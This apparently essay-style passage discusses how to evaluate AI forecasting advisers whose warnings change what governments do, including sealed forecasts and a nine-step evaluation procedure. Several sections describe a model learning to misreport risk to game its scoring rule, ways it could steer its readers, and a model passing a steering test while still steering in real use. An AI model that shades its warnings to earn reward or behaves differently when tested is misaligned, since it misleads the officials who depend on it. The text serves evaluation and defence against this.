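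Freeciv is much simpler than international politics, and its computer players follow fixed rules, whereas a real enemy adapts. But Li and colleagues found that their overall scores track models' rankings on real forecasting benchmarks, though each comparison covered only four to six models. The result is a good reason to distrust a model's estimate of what a response will achieve until someone has tested it separately.

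Large shocks are another weak point. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study cited by Lee and colleagues, examined forecasts of civilisations' treasuries. At the longest horizons, about half the outcomes fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast, when only about 10% should have. A government that relied on such a forecast would prepare for far too few disasters.

### Training a model on the results of its own warnings

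Developers can improve a model's forecasts by training it on events whose outcomes are known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the combined forecasts of models trained this way were more accurate and better calibrated than those of leading general-purpose models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes real-world outcomes as independent of the model. This is a fair description of past events, because nobody could have acted on the model's practice answers to change them.

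Training a model on the results of its forecasts can stop rewarding honesty when a government acts on those forecasts. In the running example, a response cuts the risk of attack from 70% to 10%, and the government responds to any report of at least 50%. An honest report of 70% then scores much worse than a report of 49% or 50%, so training would move the model towards those two reports, although only the 50% report triggers the response that protects the country. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

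Ordinary training on a fixed archive of such crises repeats the mistake of the retrained hospital model. If the government responded to half of the crises, the model learns to report about 40%, which is too low to trigger a response to the next one. Recording the response beside each outcome lets the model learn separate rates for crises with and without a response, provided the government didn't choose which crises to respond to by how dangerous they were.

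A model could also steer its readers even if it was never trained on its own warnings. Hudson lists four ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies, or repeated selection of the best-scoring models, might favour models that steer. A model trained only on history might detect, once in use, that its forecasts now affect events, and keep optimising its score in the new situation. Or developers might build powerful models by a method other than today's small, step-by-step corrections.

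Researchers have seen models learn this kind of steering in toy settings, including Hudson's simulated decision-maker. The other evidence for it is theoretical. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that language models are usually trained with the logarithmic scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, is proper, so their results on misreporting apply to that training too. None of this establishes that a deployed government adviser has learned to lower its warnings, but it is a good reason to keep an adviser's own warnings out of its training data, or at least to label each outcome with the government's response, since the precaution takes little effort.

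### One model with many readers

If several agencies consult the same model, each of its forecasts has more influence. Suppose five allied governments face the same threat, and each takes precautions that cut the risk by half a percentage point for every ten points of reported risk. Their combined precautions produce the smooth reaction from an earlier section, *f*(*p*) = 0.3 − 0.25*p*. If each government has its own model, the best-scoring report overstates the risk by about 1.25 points. If all five share one model, it overstates the risk by about 5.4 points, because that model's report affects the precautions of all five governments.

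When allies share an AI model, they make the same errors at the same time. If five agencies rely on one model that has a 10% chance of missing an attack, they will all miss it one time in ten, whereas five independent models with the same miss rate would all miss it about once in 100,000 cases. The agencies' agreement will look like confirmation, and methods that score forecasters by agreement will reward it. Sharing also leaves evaluators with less evidence, because if every ally acts on the same warning at once, no unprotected country is left for comparison.

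Buying five different models doesn't make their assessments fully independent if all five use the same search results. Tao and colleagues found that the four search services returned largely different pages for the same question, so an agency can gain some independence by varying the search services too.

If the model is a commercial product, the adversary can ask it the same question and learn roughly what the government has been told. The forecast can then affect the attack directly, which violates the condition that Boeken and colleagues require for a conditional forecast to be reliably correct.

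### Tests that are easier with AI

An evaluator can rerun a question with some of the evidence removed. If a model estimates a 70% risk of attack, the evaluator can delete one informant's report and put the same question to a fresh copy of the model. If the estimate drops to 20%, the warning depended on that informant, and the government can decide how far to trust them before mobilising.

If a model's forecast changes when its input is edited, the change means little without a comparison. Li and colleagues gave models placebo edits, which changed something trivial in the game, and the models moved their forecasts about as much as they did for real changes. Lee and colleagues tested one model with a meaningless condition in the question and found hardly any such reaction, so the problem may depend on the model or the wording. An evaluator who deletes a relevant document to test a forecast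 should also delete an irrelevant one and compare how far the forecast moves in each case.

Questions about past events are a fair test of an AI system only if the evidence it sees predates the outcome. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, the results all but gave away the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite filters meant to exclude later pages. For example, a website may replace a preview of a match with a report of the result but keep the original date. An evaluation unit therefore has to save the evidence at the time of the warning. It also has to use a model released before the crisis ended, because a later one may have learned the outcome in training.

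The same method can reveal steering. The evaluator gives three copies of the model the same file, but tells one that nobody will see the forecast, another that the cabinet will mobilise if the forecast risk reaches 50%, and the third that it will mobilise at 80%. All three should give the same estimate of the risk if the government does nothing. If the estimate falls to 49% for the copy that was told about the 50% threshold, the model is adjusting its warning to the reader. A model that recognises the test might pass it and still steer in real use, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

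AI also makes it practical to forecast the results of many responses. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 branches, which would be a crazy number to ask human forecasters to assess but would only increase the cost of using a model. A ministry could get separate forecasts for calling up one brigade, two brigades or all of them, each with the warning published or kept secret. Nobody has shown that these extra forecasts are accurate, and given the results in Freeciv, an evaluator should assume that many of them exaggerate the differences between responses.

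With many numbers, an evaluator can at least check whether they fit together. Suppose a model reports a 70% risk without a response, a 10% risk with one, and an 80% chance that the government will respond. Its plain forecast should then be

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22.

If a fresh copy gives a plain forecast of 40%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The check needs care if the government responds mainly in the worst crises, because the risk when it responds then differs from the risk a response would produce in an average crisis. One simpler check is that the chance of an attack by the end of June can't be lower than the chance by the end of May. These checks find forecasts that can't all be right, but a model can pass them all and still be wrong about the enemy.

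### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

A *sealed forecast* is one that an evaluator records and withholds from decision-makers until the outcome is known. Since no official has read it, it can't have changed what the government did. Sealing is hard with human analysts, who talk to colleagues and brief ministers, but easier with a copy of a model that has no contact with anyone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned sealing into a way to train and reward a model. They wanted to stop a very capable AI from using its answers to manipulate people. In their design, the model gives an answer, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually people read the answer, and the model gets a reward of zero whatever happens next. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward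 is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the model's answer, *F* is the true result, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the model does best by always predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It doesn't know in advance whether people will read this one, so they get that same prediction.

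This is close to what a government needs from a warning. If no one else warns the government, the risk of an attack is 70% when the forecast stays hidden, so the model does best by reporting 70%. If officials read that report and prevent the attack, the model is not penalized. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that questions about future dangers should work this way, because the people asking want predictions that defeat themselves.

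Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions. An evaluator who scored the published predictions would therefore have marked down a network that was working correctly.

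In the running example, this design adds an average of 0.6 attacks for each crisis in which the government goes without the warning, the same increase as withholding the response at random. The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids these extra attacks because the forecast goes unread only inside the model's own planning, but then there is no real outcome to check whether the model's simulation of that world is accurate.

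Sealing one forecast also leaves governments free to act on other warnings. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people can't see one AI's answer and ask a second AI the same question, the first may predict what will happen after they read the second's answer. Estimating the risk if nobody read either answer would require hiding both. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem, since building one such system suggests that others can be built. Warnings from human analysts, allied governments and newspapers have the same effect as a second AI's answer.

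Suppose the model's forecast is sealed, but human analysts persuade the government to respond in 80% of these crises. Attacks then follow in 22% of them, by the same arithmetic as in the consistency check. An honest forecast of 70% for the risk without a response has an expected Brier score of about 0.40, while a report of 22% scores about 0.17. Training on sealed forecasts would therefore teach the model to report 22%, a figure that depends on the analysts' warnings. If the government later dismissed its analysts and relied on the model, the 22% forecast would fall below the threshold for a response, and without a response the risk of attack would be 70%.

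An evaluator can reduce the problem by sealing a conditional forecast and scoring only the part that matches what the government did. A good time to do this is a trial period of about a year, in which the government relies on its usual analysts and the evaluator seals everything the model produces. Nobody loses a warning they would otherwise have had, and the evaluator learns how well the model predicts the results of the government's chosen responses. The trial still can't test the model's forecasts of what would happen without a response in the kinds of crisis where the government always acts on its analysts' warnings.

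### A proof and a forecast of harm

Evaluators may be able to judge some of an AI adviser's findings without waiting. For example, if an adviser finds a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers, a computer program could confirm the proof that the attack works.

The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems far faster than expected. No government decision can make the proof wrong, so an evaluator can give the system full credit for it immediately.

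The attack might not yet break the codes that the government uses, so its implications for security are a separate question. Claims about how fast the attack will improve, and when anyone will have a quantum computer able to run it, are forecasts.

Suppose the adviser then warns that a hostile state has a 70% chance of reading the government's secret messages within 15 years if the government keeps its vulnerable codes, and a 10% chance if it replaces them. If the government replaces the codes and its messages stay secret, the proof stands but the 70% estimate remains untested. Keeping the old codes might not test it either, because a spy service that can read someone's messages has every reason to hide it.

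Officials may mistakenly trust an AI model's forecast because the proof accompanying it was right. A model's success at proving difficult theorems is a reason to trust its proofs, but it is little evidence that the warnings it gives a 70% probability come true 70% of the time. The Y2K warnings also combined a checkable claim with a forecast.

If the government keeps the attack secret so that nobody can use it, outsiders cannot test the harm it might have caused, or even the proof, which would otherwise be easy to check.

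### A procedure for an evaluation unit

The unit should be separate from both the agency that runs the model and the ministry that acts on its warnings. In this example, the model's warning on 20 March puts the chance that the neighbour will attack between 15 April and 30 June at 70% if the government does nothing and 10% if it calls up all its reserves. The government calls up all its reserves, and the neighbour does not attack.

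1. Record the forecast before any official reads it. Save the exact question, both probabilities, the responses they refer to, the version of the model, its instructions and every document it read. The step has failed if the record contains only "70%", or if anyone can edit it later.

2. Score the claims that the response can't change. The unit checks the number of battalions at the border and whether the bridging equipment moved by 2 April, before the government decided. It should worry if the model does no better than a rule that predicts no change from last week.

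3. Rerun the forecast on altered files. Fresh copies get the file without its main source, without an irrelevant document, and with different statements about who will read the answer. If the 70% drops to 49% when the model is told that the cabinet acts at 50%, the unit should stop using its warnings until it knows why. If removing the irrelevant document matters as much as removing the main source, the figure is too unstable to use.

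4. Check that the numbers agree. If the model also gives an 80% chance that the government will call up the reserves, its plain forecast should be near 22%. A large gap that the model can't explain by the government's habit of responding to worse crises is a failure.

5. Keep some forecasts sealed. The unit seals everything during the trial period, and afterwards only forecasts on matters where a missed warning would do little harm. It should never seal the border warning itself. For each sealed forecast, it lists the other warnings that reached the government. Sealing has failed if an official learns the number, or if the unit treats the outcome as a test of the no-response risk when human analysts had already prompted a response.

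6. Write down what the government did, using documents from before the outcome. Here the record would show a full call-up of the reserves, completed by 15 April. If two people who don't know how the crisis ended can't agree on which response took place, the forecast defined its responses too loosely to score.

7. Score only the figure for the response that took place. With no attack, the 10% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.01, and the unit marks the 70% as untested. If the 70% appears in the accuracy record with a penalty of 0.49, the unit has punished a warning for being heeded. Over 50 similar cases with a full response, about five attacks should follow. Ten or more would happen by luck only about one time in 40, and would suggest that the model overstates what mobilisation achieves. Developers who want these outcomes for training should get them only with the response attached.

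8. Estimate the untested figure from other evidence. The unit looks for orders in the enemy's archives, similar warnings that the government ignored, and results from simulated crises where both branches can run. It might conclude that the no-response risk was between 40% and 80%. A range that narrows just because the border stayed quiet is a sign of failure.

9. Decide how far to trust the system for each kind of decision. With an attack costing 100 units and mobilisation 15, calling up the reserves was worthwhile if the no-response risk was above 25%, provided the 10% figure is right. The whole of the unit's range is above that, so the government can trust the model enough to mobilise without believing the exact figure of 70%. A response that costs 50 units would need a no-response risk above 60%, and for that the government should want evidence from outside the model. The unit should repeat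 the tests for every new version of the model. If one quiet spring greatly changes its trust in the system, in either direction, it is reading far too much into the outcome.
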